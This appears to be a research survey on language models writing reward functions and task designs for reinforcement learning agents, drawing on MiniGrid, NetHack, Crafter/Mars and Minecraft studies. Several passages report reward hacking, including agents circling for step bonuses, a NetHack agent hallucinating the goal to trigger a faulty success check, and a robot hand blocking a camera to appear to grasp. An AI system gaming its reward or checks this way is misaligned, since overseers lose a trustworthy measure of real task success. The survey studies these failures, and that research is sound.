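Placeholders best measure the effect of missing names, which lowered scores by 3.7 points on the classes and 6.9 on the contest solutions. Replacing the placeholders with false names lowered scores by another 0.3 points on the classes but raised them by 3.7 on the contest solutions. There were only 37 classes, so one program is worth 2.7 points and the 0.3-point difference is not meaningful. Overall, false names therefore did no more harm than missing ones. The look-alike strings did the most harm, although they carry no information about what the code does, presumably because the models had trouble telling them apart.

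Renaming may hurt performance partly because it makes memorized programs harder to recall. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with false names. Familiar names seem to help models recall programs they have seen, and the word "MiniGrid" might do the same.

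False names did little harm in this test because the code fully determines the output. A model that traces the code step by step can ignore the name `compute_max` and determine that the function adds. A reward designer that hasn't seen the room's rules has nothing comparable to trace.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested cases in which the evidence did less to determine the answer, so names could have more influence. Five language models predicted numbers from a few examples. In one task, they predicted how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. The depth equalled the width in every example, so only the names indicated which input mattered more. The models mostly followed the names, and swapping the two names generally reversed the pattern in their predictions.

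The researchers then replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. They scored the predictions from +1, for following the roles the names imply, to −1, for following the opposite roles:

| Contradicting examples | Meaningful names | Neutral descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | −0.24 | −0.86 |

After five contradicting examples, models that saw no meaningful names had almost fully adopted the relation in the data, while models that saw the names had moved only slightly past the neutral midpoint of 0. In this test, a false name clearly did more harm than a missing one. When Ma, Chen and colleagues used 20 examples and increased the share that contradicted the names, the influence of the names declined towards zero. The odds on the decoy behaved the same way in the earlier arithmetic. A Bayesian model fitted four of the five language models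 well. The weight of the prior ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, where 1 means ignoring the examples.

The kind of false name matters too. On 20 real datasets, with five examples each, correct names raised the median R² (a measure of fit in which 1 is perfect) by 0.343 compared with no names. When the names were shuffled among the variables, the gain was 0.046, so mismatched names were nearly useless but not harmful on average. Swapping `lava` and `goal` differs from a random shuffle because it consistently points to the same wrong answer.

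Together these experiments suggest that false names do more damage than missing ones when other evidence is weak, and that the difference shrinks as the evidence becomes conclusive. A designer that writes a reward before any interaction with the environment has little other evidence, so false names may harm it more than missing ones. This is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments tested such a designer with swapped names.

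### What makes a label neutral

Measuring the harm from false names requires a condition in which the names mean nothing, which is harder to create than it sounds. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) built a game in which a model has to open a set of locked doors. Searching a door turns up keys and shards, and one pair of shards combines into a machine that supplies missing keys. To stop the model from relying on its knowledge of crafting games, they gave the doors, keys, shards and machine new random labels in every episode. They tested three kinds of label with Claude Opus, using identical worlds and 40 episodes for each kind.

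The first kind of name was an invented word, such as `mifkand` or `skond`. Claude solved 24 of the 40 episodes, but it treated the words as names from a fantasy game and made up rules to go with them. In one episode it invented a hint, "THREE AS ONE", then a "rune-sphere" that would reset the vault and a "wardbane" that would destroy something else it had invented. It also wrote its own victory messages.

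Random strings such as `5GOSZE6r` had no misleading associations, but Claude couldn't keep track of them. It forgot what it was holding, tried to use objects that didn't exist, and solved none of the 40 episodes. With single letters, it solved 26 without inventing rules or losing track of the names, so the researchers used letters from then on.

The gap between 24 and 26 is well within chance. The invented words would have seemed neutral from success alone, and the problem was visible only in the transcripts. The game's opening message mentioned a sealed vault under all three schemes, so that setting alone wasn't enough to produce the fantasy.

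As a precaution, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues filtered out invented words that began or ended with a real four-letter word, but one of their own examples, `varmkey`, ends in "key", a word that matters in this game. They also assigned labels at random, so that any association a label carried would favour no particular role on average. This works for associations that differ between labels but doesn't remove one that all the labels share, such as sounding like fantasy.

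An experimenter who compared the random strings with ordinary names would have seen success fall to zero and might have blamed the loss of meaning, when the model was actually having trouble copying strings like `5GOSZE6r` correctly. The look-alike strings in Le and colleagues' test probably had the same flaw. Replacement names that are hard to use make the loss of meaning look more harmful than it is, and make reversed meaning look mild by comparison.

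Even plain labels can carry hints. The labels `object_1`, `object_2` and `object_3` could suggest an order for using the objects, and `k` could suggest a key. Redrawing the labels for each run deals with both problems if the experimenter also shuffles the order in which the prompt lists the objects.

An experimenter can test a set of labels before using it. If the model sees only the labels and has to pick the goal object, it should do no better than chance over many random assignments. The experimenter can then ask the model to list what it is carrying after a long exchange, which would have immediately revealed the problem with the random strings. The experimenter can also run the experiment with two different sets of neutral labels. If success differs greatly between them, as it did between letters and random strings, the labels are affecting the result, and neither set can serve as a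 baseline until the experimenter knows why.

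## What goes wrong in reward functions that models write

Language models can write bad rewards even when every name is accurate. If an experimenter gives a model false names and it writes a bad reward, the experimenter therefore still has to show that the names caused the failure. Wang and colleagues collected many failures in rooms with accurate names, where the object named `key` really is a key. Their study of reward design gives some idea of how often a model fails when nothing misleads it.

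### One attempt at a reward

The study used 13 tasks, nine from MiniGrid and four with simulated robots. Agents trained under five conditions: the task's own reward alone, a reward that Claude Haiku wrote in one attempt, a reward that Haiku revised after seeing training results, a reward that people wrote and tuned, and a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Most conditions had ten training runs, and Haiku wrote a new reward for each run that used one. The table gives the percentage success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 episodes for seven of the MiniGrid tasks.

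| Task | Task reward only | One attempt | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |

KeyCorridor puts an object behind a locked door off a corridor and hides the key in another room. In UnlockPickup, the agent must get a box from behind a locked door, and ObstructedMaze adds a hidden key and an obstacle. FourRooms only requires the agent to find a goal square, and LavaGap requires it to pass through a gap in a strip of lava. No condition reached 1% on the other two grid tasks. The curiosity bonus never exceeded 1% in the larger DoorKey room at any of the three strengths tried.

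A single attempt helped most in that larger DoorKey room, but few runs came close to the average success rate of 58.3%. The ten success rates had a standard deviation of 47.3 points, which is possible on a scale of 0 to 100 only if most of them lie near one end or the other. Haiku's rewards therefore mostly either worked or failed outright. Which program Haiku wrote mattered far more than luck in training. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on one of these rewards, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, whereas ten different rewards with the same random seed gave 47.5.

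In three tasks, one attempt did worse than no shaping. The small DoorKey room is so easy that shaping could only hurt performance. FourRooms has nothing to pick up or unlock, so a designer has few milestones to reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the bonuses there interfered with exploration. Human-written rewards did even worse in FourRooms, so the problem isn't unique to language models.

Wang and colleagues give two sets of success rates for LavaGap. In their main results, agents succeeded 64.3% of the time with either the task reward or the one-attempt reward, and 88.8% with the revised reward. A later passage, using "corrected task-success accounting", gives the 38.2% and 54.4% in the table. The first count may have gone wrong because an episode can end in the lava as well as at the goal, and a shaped reward can be positive either way. If the corrected figures are right, agents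 did worse even with the revised rewards than with no shaping.

### Walking in circles

One of Haiku's reward functions for the larger DoorKey room gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting plenty of reward but solving only about 5% of episodes.

The agent could earn more by circling than by reaching the goal. Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A loop with three forward steps to every turn earns an average of 0.015 per step, which is worth about 0.015 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1.5 if the loop never ends. Reaching the goal earns at most 1 and stops further rewards. Wang and colleagues call this failure reward flooding, since small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing.

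To see how common each failure was, they labelled 49 of the reward functions that had gone back to Haiku for revision. They attributed 23 to flooding and 17 to the interface errors they call "semantic/API misunderstanding". One gave bonuses too small to matter, and the remaining eight were mixed or had no clear fault. Interface errors were the more common failure in MiniGrid, while flooding dominated in the robot tasks.

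Flooding, like the interface errors, does not come from misunderstanding what a key or a patch of lava is for. The reward function that rewarded forward steps was presumably meant to get the agent to the goal, but it measured progress poorly. Such errors are roughly what one would expect in rooms with accurate names, where semantic priors are correct. Because they occur even there, a test with reversed names needs the original room as a comparison. Haiku's average in the larger DoorKey room was 42 points short of perfect even with every name correct, so an experimenter who saw only the reversed room might blame all of Haiku's failures on the names.

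The interface errors came largely from an incomplete description of the interface. They disappeared when Wang and colleagues used a fuller prompt that listed the number for every object, colour and action, named every available data field, and warned against repeated bonuses. With this prompt, Haiku's one-attempt success rate rose from 58.3% to 79.2% in the larger DoorKey room and from 31.2% to 52.1% in KeyCorridor. These figures come from separate runs with very wide spreads, and the warning about bonuses may account for part of the gain.

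The fuller prompt also contains lines such as `5=key` and `9=lava`. An experimenter who masks a room has to replace the words in these lines but keep the numbers, because deleting the whole list would bring back the interface errors. Success would then drop because the prompt no longer defined the numbers, but the drop would look like an effect of removing the words' meaning.

### When accurate messages get in the way

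More description isn't always better, even when it is accurate. Removing the messages that report events such as an opened door made no clear difference in DoorKey but may have helped in KeyCorridor, where agents trained with revised rewards succeeded 55.2% of the time with the messages and 86.8% without them.

After examining the programs, Wang and colleagues suggest that the messages led Haiku to write overly specific rules. Without the messages, Haiku relied more on where the agent was and what it was carrying. If so, accurate wording can mislead a designer by drawing its attention to events that are easy to name.

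The evidence for this is weak, though. Each average comes from only five runs with independently written rewards, and the runs with messages had a standard deviation of 41 points. Their average therefore has a standard error of about 18 points, so a gap of 31.6 could easily be chance. The main experiment also used the messages, and its ten runs averaged 86.7%, almost exactly the smaller test's average without them.

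### Feeding the results back

The revised rewards come from a procedure that Wang and colleagues call diagnostic refinement. It treats a bad reward as a bug to find and fix:

1. Haiku writes a reward, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes.
2. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the search stops.
3. Otherwise, simple rules look for known problems. High reward with low success triggers a warning about reward hacking. If both are low, the warning is that the bonuses are too weak.
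4. Haiku receives its old program, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a new version.
5. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

In one DoorKey search, the first program included a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the key, and the trial agent succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku replaced this with a reward for progress across the room, and success rose to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and door raised it to 78%. The last version dropped the repeated exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for standing still for more than 60 steps. The fully trained agent succeeded 99% of the time.

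Longer training doesn't explain the gains. Agents that trained on a one-attempt reward for as many episodes as the whole procedure uses reached 57.9% in DoorKey and 54.8% in KeyCorridor, compared with 97.6% and 86.7% after refinement. A harder question is which part of the feedback did the work, and Wang and colleagues tested this by leaving parts out:

| What Haiku received with its old program | DoorKey, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
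|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the improvement came from the fixed list, which people wrote after seeing what Haiku got wrong in rooms like these. The list includes an instruction not to give per-step bonuses, a note that action 0 is a left turn, and a recommendation to track the agent's position. The further gain from specific warnings could not be distinguished from chance, and in DoorKey much of it came from a single run that reached 1% without the warnings and 100% with them.

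The procedure also depends on an accurate success rate, which MiniGrid supplies. Haiku knew the goal and could see how often the agent reached it. A designer who isn't told the goal would have neither piece of information, so these gains are weak evidence about whether the procedure would help a designer recover from a wrong guess about what counts as success.

#### False alarms

The rule for reward hacking would catch an agent that treats the key as treasure, but it can also flag one that is learning well. Suppose a sensible reward function gives 0.5 for fetching the key and 0.5 for opening the door. Halfway through training, an agent may do both in every episode without yet having found the goal. It gets a reward of 1.0 per episode with no successes, so Haiku receives a warning about reward hacking even though the agent only needed more training.

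Something like this may have happened in KeyCorridor. When Wang and colleagues switched the rule off, success rose from 71% to 100%, though each condition had only three runs.

Two of the robot tasks, in which a simulated body has to run or hop forward, have no defined point of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero while rewards reached about 2,000. As a result, Haiku was falsely told of reward hacking in every round and kept removing useful parts of its program. On the hopping task, the resulting agents scored 525, compared with 882 for agents trained for just as long on the ordinary reward. Replacing the detection rule with one based on whether the reward rises or falls ended the false alarms but did not reliably improve results.

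#### Three models and a fairer comparison

The fuller prompt allowed a stricter test of refinement. Each pair of runs started from the same reward function, with the same instructions and random seed. One agent trained on that function as it was, and the other on a revised version. Wang and colleagues ran ten pairs per row with Haiku, with Opus 5, a larger Anthropic model, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro:

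| Model | Task | One attempt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Testing six differences makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the six remained statistically significant.

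Refinement may still help despite this result. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, it improved four runs and left the other six tied. If refinement had no effect, each of the four changes would be equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, and the probability of all four going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5%. The correction multiplies this by six, giving 75%. With six ties, no improvement in the other four runs, however large, could have passed the test. The stronger models had little left to fix, and ten pairs are too few to measure a small benefit.

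The differences between Haiku's results on KeyCorridor are harder to explain. Refined rewards reached 86.7% in the main experiment, but the smaller reruns gave 71% and 55.2%, and the matched test gave 46.5%. The prompts weren't identical, but the fuller one should have helped, if anything. The 86.7% was probably partly luck. A simpler search, which wrote two rewards and improved the better one without any warnings, did about as well as refinement on both tasks with the same number of model calls and training episodes.

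### Hallucinating the goal

Refinement can correct a bad reward only if the success signal is right. In *Motif*'s 2023 NetHack experiments, the success signal registered success when the goal only appeared to have been reached.

In NetHack, the oracle is more than five levels down in the dungeon, and the game's reward was 50 for reaching it and nothing otherwise. Klissarov and colleagues added this reward to one derived from Llama 2's preferences among game messages, and weighted the two so that one success was worth as much as 5,000 messages with a score of 1. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations. The agent was credited with completing it in about 30% of episodes, but it almost never left the first level, so it was usually getting the reward without reaching the oracle.

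The agent ate a mould that causes hallucinations instead of finding the oracle. It had to survive for thousands of turns to reach the mould. After eating it, the agent had to stop fighting and stay near a monster, even one that was attacking it, until the monster looked like the oracle.

Hallucination is in effect the game's own reversed version, in which an ordinary monster is displayed with the goal's picture. Only the success check relied on that misleading picture. Llama 2 had not mistaken anything for the oracle, and its preferences were mostly sensible ones, such as going downstairs and killing monsters.

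Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. An agent trained only on Llama 2's reward fought well and stayed alive longer, while one trained only on the game's reward never discovered the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards that are harmless separately lead to bad behaviour when added together. Llama 2's reward kept the agent alive long enough to find the mould, and the game's reward rewarded it for repeating the trick. Two of the messages that scored highest under Llama 2's reward were offers of a corpse to eat, which may have helped the agent find the first step.

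With a differently worded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. A small difference in how Llama 2 compared messages was apparently enough to change which solution the agent learned. Someone reading the two prompts would have had little chance of predicting which one would lead to the real oracle.

Klissarov and colleagues then changed the check so that success didn't count while the agent was hallucinating. Agents still completed this version, though less often. The fix was one extra condition, but someone had to watch the agent play to know it was needed, because a 30% success rate on a famously hard task had looked like a good result.

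#### What later work made of it

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues acknowledged the trick and kept the oracle task among their benchmarks because it is still hard and its reward is sparse. That is defensible for comparing how well methods explore, but a score on the original task doesn't show whether an agent found the oracle or only something that looked like it.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, though they give the success rate as 40%, higher than the original figure. They point out that earlier algorithms had never found this loophole, and conclude that knowledge from a language model made the agent better at exploring and so better at cheating. The comparison with earlier agents supports this conclusion. The result with the reworded prompt complicates it, because the agent in that case also had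 a language model's guidance and used it to solve the task properly.

The collection has other cases in which an agent was rewarded for only appearing to do a task. In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand was holding an object, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. An agent in Minecraft found that clicking on a recipe and closing the menu at the right moment made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. A language model did not write the reward in either case.

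### Tasks that run but cannot be learned

In MiniGrid and NetHack, the designer supplied only the reward for an existing task. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, asked language models to build whole training tasks for simulated robots. Given a description and a robot file, a system had to specify what the robot observes, how it acts, what earns reward and when an episode ends. This allows more kinds of design error, because parts that are each reasonable may not fit together.

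The study covered five tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, walking with a four-legged robot called Ant, walking with a humanoid, reaching for a position with a robot arm, and lifting an object. Each system made ten attempts at each. The researchers counted how many of the generated programs ran, and how many produced a robot that could do the task. Adding up the five tasks gives these totals out of 50:

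| System | Programs that ran | Robots that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ARPG, the researchers' own system | 44 | 36 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 13 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 28 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2, revising from error messages | 31 | 11 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced the most programs that ran, but 10 of its 13 successes were on the easy pole-balancing task. On the other four tasks, 37 of its 40 programs ran, but only 3 trained the robot adequately. Error messages therefore help fix crashes but not most other mistakes, because an unlearnable task stops the robot from improving without producing an error message.

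#### Forward, but in whose direction?

Je-Gal and colleagues inspected some of the failed programs. In one of Codex's designs, Ant was supposed to walk in a fixed direction across the floor, and the reward was for speed in that direction. But the observations gave the robot's velocity relative to its own body, and the design didn't include a way to convert this to velocity across the floor. A program that uses the body-relative velocity unconverted rewards the robot for moving in whatever direction it faces. If Ant turns 90 degrees away from the intended direction and walks ahead at one metre per second, it makes no progress in that direction but still gets the full reward for speed.

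This is close to Haiku's mistake in DoorKey. "Forward" can mean towards the destination or towards wherever the walker is facing, and both designers rewarded the second when they needed the first. The meaning of a familiar word played a part, so these errors are closer to the effects of a semantic prior than a missing import is. But the interface used the word correctly, so it wasn't misleading in the way a false name is, and a fuller description of the coordinates would have made its meaning clear.

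#### Rewards and endings that work against each other

Several of Claude Code's designs for Ant multiplied forward speed by scores for facing the right way and staying upright. If both scores are 0.5, the robot earns a quarter of the full reward for its speed. An untrained robot staggers, so it earns little for its first useful movements.

One such reward also included separate terms for posture, heading and height, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. If each score peaks at 1, a robot that stands still in the right pose receives 1.7 per step, and an early fall subtracts 5. Standing still is then a safe way to collect steady reward until the robot learns a gait. Walking well would bring more reward, but the robot has to risk many falls to learn how.

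A Codex design for the humanoid ended the episode if any part other than the feet touched something with a force above 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram, so the robot couldn't practise catching itself. In some of the lifting tasks, the reward for raising the object applied only after the program registered a grasp. A robot that nudged the object upwards without grasping it earned no reward for raising it.

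Je-Gal and colleagues attribute these failures to designing interdependent parts without checking that they agree. ARPG defines the goal first, then the variables needed to measure it, then the limits, and then the reward, with checks along the way. When the researchers had it write these parts in parallel, it no longer succeeded at reaching or lifting, although nearly all the programs still ran.

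The checks also produced errors. An audit compared 420 checklist items before and after 60 corrections. The corrections fixed 130 problems, left 74 in place and introduced 30 new ones. A designer that revises its own work can spoil parts that were right, as Haiku did after its false alarms.

#### A shorter description

Another test is relevant to goal inference. Je-Gal and colleagues removed the explicit hints about objectives, limits and useful variables from the description of the humanoid walking task, then checked whether each system's design was sound, mostly by inspecting it. ARPG produced a sound design in 8 of 10 attempts. Its checks intervened most often when it was defining the objective and choosing the variables, the steps where it had to work out what success meant.

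Codex produced 7 sound designs in ten attempts with the short description and only 1 in ten with the full one, a difference large enough to take seriously. The researchers suggest that the short description let Codex fall back on general knowledge of how walking robots are trained, whereas the long one added details that it failed to combine. Walking is also one of the most common tasks in robot learning, so filling gaps in the description with standard choices will usually be right.

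## Familiar-looking worlds with changed rules

In a changed-rules world, things keep their usual appearance and names but have different effects, so standard choices are no longer right. A reward designer may have the right goal but reward the wrong steps towards it. If the task is to place a table, for example, it may reward chopping wood when tables require diamonds. Recognising the objects correctly doesn't prevent this error and may cause it, because a designer that didn't recognise the table would have no reason to expect wood to matter.

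Most tests in such worlds measure how well language models play or plan. Only one of the studies below also has a model write rewards.

### From Crafter to Mars

Crafter is a small game similar to Minecraft, in which Du and colleagues tested rewards for reaching suggested subgoals. The player explores a map of 64×64 squares, sees a 7×9 area at a time and chooses among 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or placing a table, and the player must find food and drink to survive.

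*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes three parts of this game. Changes to terrain affect where things are and what the ground does, so trees may grow near sand and lava may be harmless. Changes to survival affect creatures and food, so a cow may attack and eating a zombie may restore health. Changes to task dependencies affect what a block yields, which tool can mine it and what materials a table requires. Each tool still requires the same materials, because its name reveals them. The agent always receives the list of achievements, so it doesn't have to infer the goal.

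Some changes can be described as changes to either the rules or the pictures. Tang and colleagues describe one kind of change as coal that looks like stone, but a player could equally call it stone that yields coal.

Random changes could easily produce a game that nobody can finish, so Tang and colleagues check each world with software. One check searches the prerequisites for deadlocks, such as needing a wooden pickaxe to collect wood. Another looks for materials the player can't reach, and a simulation of the whole game tests whether supplies will last. The designers also require a way to regain anything the player can lose, such as health. An agent's failure therefore can't be due to an impossible task, although the checks don't make the worlds equally hard.

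### Bonuses when stone yields diamonds

In one of the examples in *Mars*, mining a stone block yields a diamond and placing a table costs two diamonds. Suppose the task is to make a stone pickaxe, which still takes wood, stone and a nearby table. In ordinary Crafter, the player chops wood, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe, mines stone with it and then makes the stone pickaxe. A designer who knows this route might write these rewards:

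| Reward | Purpose in ordinary Crafter | Effect in the altered world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each of the first two pieces of wood | Material for the table and tools | Helps with the pickaxe but not the table |
| 0.1 for each of the first five stone blocks mined | To obtain stone | Helps for two blocks, then misleads |
| 0.2 for placing a table | Needed for making tools | Still helps |
| 1 for making the stone pickaxe | The task itself | Still correct |

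The first two stone blocks supply the diamonds for the table, so the mining bonus helps for a reason the designer never considered. The next three blocks yield three more diamonds but no stone. The agent can collect 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9 per episode without holding any stone. Making the pickaxe would earn it another 1, but the reward doesn't guide it to whichever block yields stone.

Wang and colleagues' rule for detecting reward hacking would flag this case, because the reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is zero. But if the designer responded by deleting the mining bonus, it would remove the only reward that leads the agent to the diamonds it needs for the table.

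A small code change would make the mining bonus more reliable by rewarding the agent when the amount of stone in its inventory rises, instead of when it mines a stone block. In ordinary Crafter, the two versions are equivalent. In the altered world, the inventory version gives no reward for diamonds and rewards the agent as soon as it finds the real source of stone. However, it no longer leads the agent to the diamonds, so the agent has to discover by itself how to get a table.

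Adding a condition that is sensible in ordinary Crafter could make the reward worse. Mining stone there requires a wooden pickaxe, so the designer might reward mining only while the agent holds one. In this world, the agent needs a table to make that pickaxe and two diamonds to place the table. If diamonds come only from stone blocks, the agent must be able to mine stone by hand, and the conditional bonus would not reward it for doing so.

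The bonuses are capped, so making the pickaxe still earns the most reward, but the wrong beliefs make that outcome harder to find.

### GPT-4 in seven altered worlds

Tang and colleagues chose seven altered worlds. Three had one kind of change, three had two kinds, and one had all three kinds. They trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DreamerV3, from scratch in each world for a million steps. The GPT-4 agents read a text description of the screen and had at most five episodes to learn from.

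ReAct, the simplest agent in the table, writes out its reasoning between actions. Skill Library also stores plans that worked. Induction from Reflection adds a step in which GPT-4 writes down hypotheses about the game's rules. The table gives average rewards. An agent earns 1 point for each achievement and 0.1 for each point of health it gains, and loses 0.1 for each point of health it loses.

| World | PPO | DreamerV3 | ReAct | Skill Library | Induction from Reflection |
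|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 1.9 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Terrain | −0.1 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Survival | −0.6 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Task dependencies | 2.1 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Terrain and survival | 0.0 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Terrain and tasks | −0.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Survival and tasks | −0.6 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| All three | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

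These results are mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old, but they show which changes lowered its performance most. New terrain alone had little effect on the GPT-4 agents' performance, but new task dependencies cut Skill Library's reward from 8.0 to 1.5. Tang and colleagues attribute this drop partly to Skill Library's memory, which keeps only successful plans and so has no record of which assumptions failed.

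They also tested how much of the problem came from not knowing the rules. In the world with altered survival and tasks, ReAct's reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9 when the prompt stated the rules. It earned 7.9 in ordinary Crafter, also with the rules in the prompt. Stating the rules closed about half of the gap. The rest may come from trouble applying unfamiliar rules, or the altered world may be harder.

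Learning the rules from experience was difficult too. By GPT-4's own grading, the notes from Induction from Reflection covered only about 28% of the true rules. Terrain rules were the easiest to work out and task dependencies the hardest.

### How much of the drop has closed

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns rules as code. A language model predicts whether an action will succeed, and the system compares the prediction with what happens. The model writes rules based on the agent's experience and translates them into short Python functions. The system keeps the functions that correct the most wrong predictions, and these override the model when they disagree with it.

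WALL-E 2.0 learned from 5,600 steps in the game, while DreamerV3 used a million. Its average reward across the seven altered worlds was 6.7, compared with 5.5 for Induction from Reflection and 7.9 for DreamerV3. WALL-E 2.0 earned 30% less in the altered worlds than in ordinary Crafter, while Induction from Reflection earned 39% less.

Grouping the worlds by whether their task dependencies changed gives a less encouraging picture:

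| Average reward | DreamerV3 | Induction from Reflection | WALL-E 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 11.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Three worlds with ordinary task dependencies | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Four worlds with altered task dependencies | 7.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

In the first group, WALL-E 2.0 did slightly better than in ordinary Crafter, largely because it earned a reward of 13.8 in the survival world. In the second group, both language-model agents lost 56% of their ordinary reward, so that part of the drop had not shrunk at all. With all three changes at once, WALL-E 2.0 earned a reward of only 1.3.

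DreamerV3 has no prior knowledge of stone or tables, so its results roughly show how much harder the altered worlds are for any learner. It lost 35% in the second group. The language-model agents lost more, which may be because of wrong expectations, though DreamerV3 also had far more practice.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules capture single mechanisms well but not combinations. Another possible reason is that their system predicts only whether an action succeeds or fails, assuming that this determines what happens next. When mining stone succeeds but yields a diamond, the system could correctly predict success and still be wrong about the result.

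Published *Mars* results appear to stop in 2025. The leaderboard lists only language-model agents built on GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Models have improved so much since then that these results are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

### Wrong amounts and wrong ingredients

In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a game manual and divides a task into skills, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. For each skill, it states what the agent needs beforehand and what the skill produces, and writes code to compute the reward and recognise success. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each skill, and a planner puts the skills in order.

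Zabounidis and colleagues tested the system on Craftax-Classic, which is closely related to Crafter, with the task of collecting a diamond. The model's estimate of the materials needed was 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, but 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron were enough. The estimate was apparently based on recipes from Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes three iron instead of one.

To correct such errors, the model compares its description of a skill with records of about ten successful attempts. It needs the full records because an agent that started with too little iron may have picked up more along the way. Without this correction step, success at collecting a diamond fell from 88.2% to 67.3%. Success at growing and eating a plant fell from 90.7% to zero, because the manual didn't mention that the agent must survive for about 600 steps while the plant ripens.

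Zabounidis and colleagues then changed the recipes after training and measured success at collecting a diamond:

| Change to the recipes | Ordinary PPO agent | SCALAR without new corrections | SCALAR with new corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe takes 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe takes 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Table takes 3 wood instead of 2 | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |
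| Iron sword takes 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

One extra piece of wood for the table almost completely stopped SCALAR from reaching a diamond, while the PPO agent, which has no skill descriptions, barely noticed. The damage in that row must therefore have come from SCALAR's outdated description. Its earlier corrections may have made it more fragile, because an agent that collects 19 wood wouldn't run short if the table needed one more. (The sword isn't needed for diamonds, so PPO's drop in the last row is hard to explain.)

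All these changes affect how much of each material is needed, but not which materials. An agent that is one iron short will sometimes find another piece nearby and succeed, which gives the model a success to learn from. If a table requires two diamonds, an agent trained to gather wood is much less likely to have them when it tries to place the table. If the agent never succeeds, the model would have to work out the mistake from failures alone.

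Zabounidis and colleagues write that the model's general assumptions, that wood leads to tools and tools lead to mining, were broadly right. They say it is an open question whether their method works when such knowledge is systematically wrong rather than just imprecise, and they suggest testing it in worlds that violate common sense.

#### Minecraft with different recipes

In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already tested planning under that kind of error, using a text version of Minecraft in which the agent carries out every valid step perfectly. They replaced the ingredients for some items and the action that produces the item (mining, crafting or smelting) for others, and in some tests they changed both. With the strongest changes, the agent's initial knowledge was enough to obtain 9 of the 67 goal items, down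 from 16. That knowledge came from Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three human-written plans.

The XENON agent stores its recipes outside the language model, and its only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. If all three actions keep failing for an item, it treats the listed ingredients as wrong and replaces them with those of similarly named items. If three revisions don't work, it gathers eight of every resource it has found useful so far and tries again. After a success, it records what the attempt used up.

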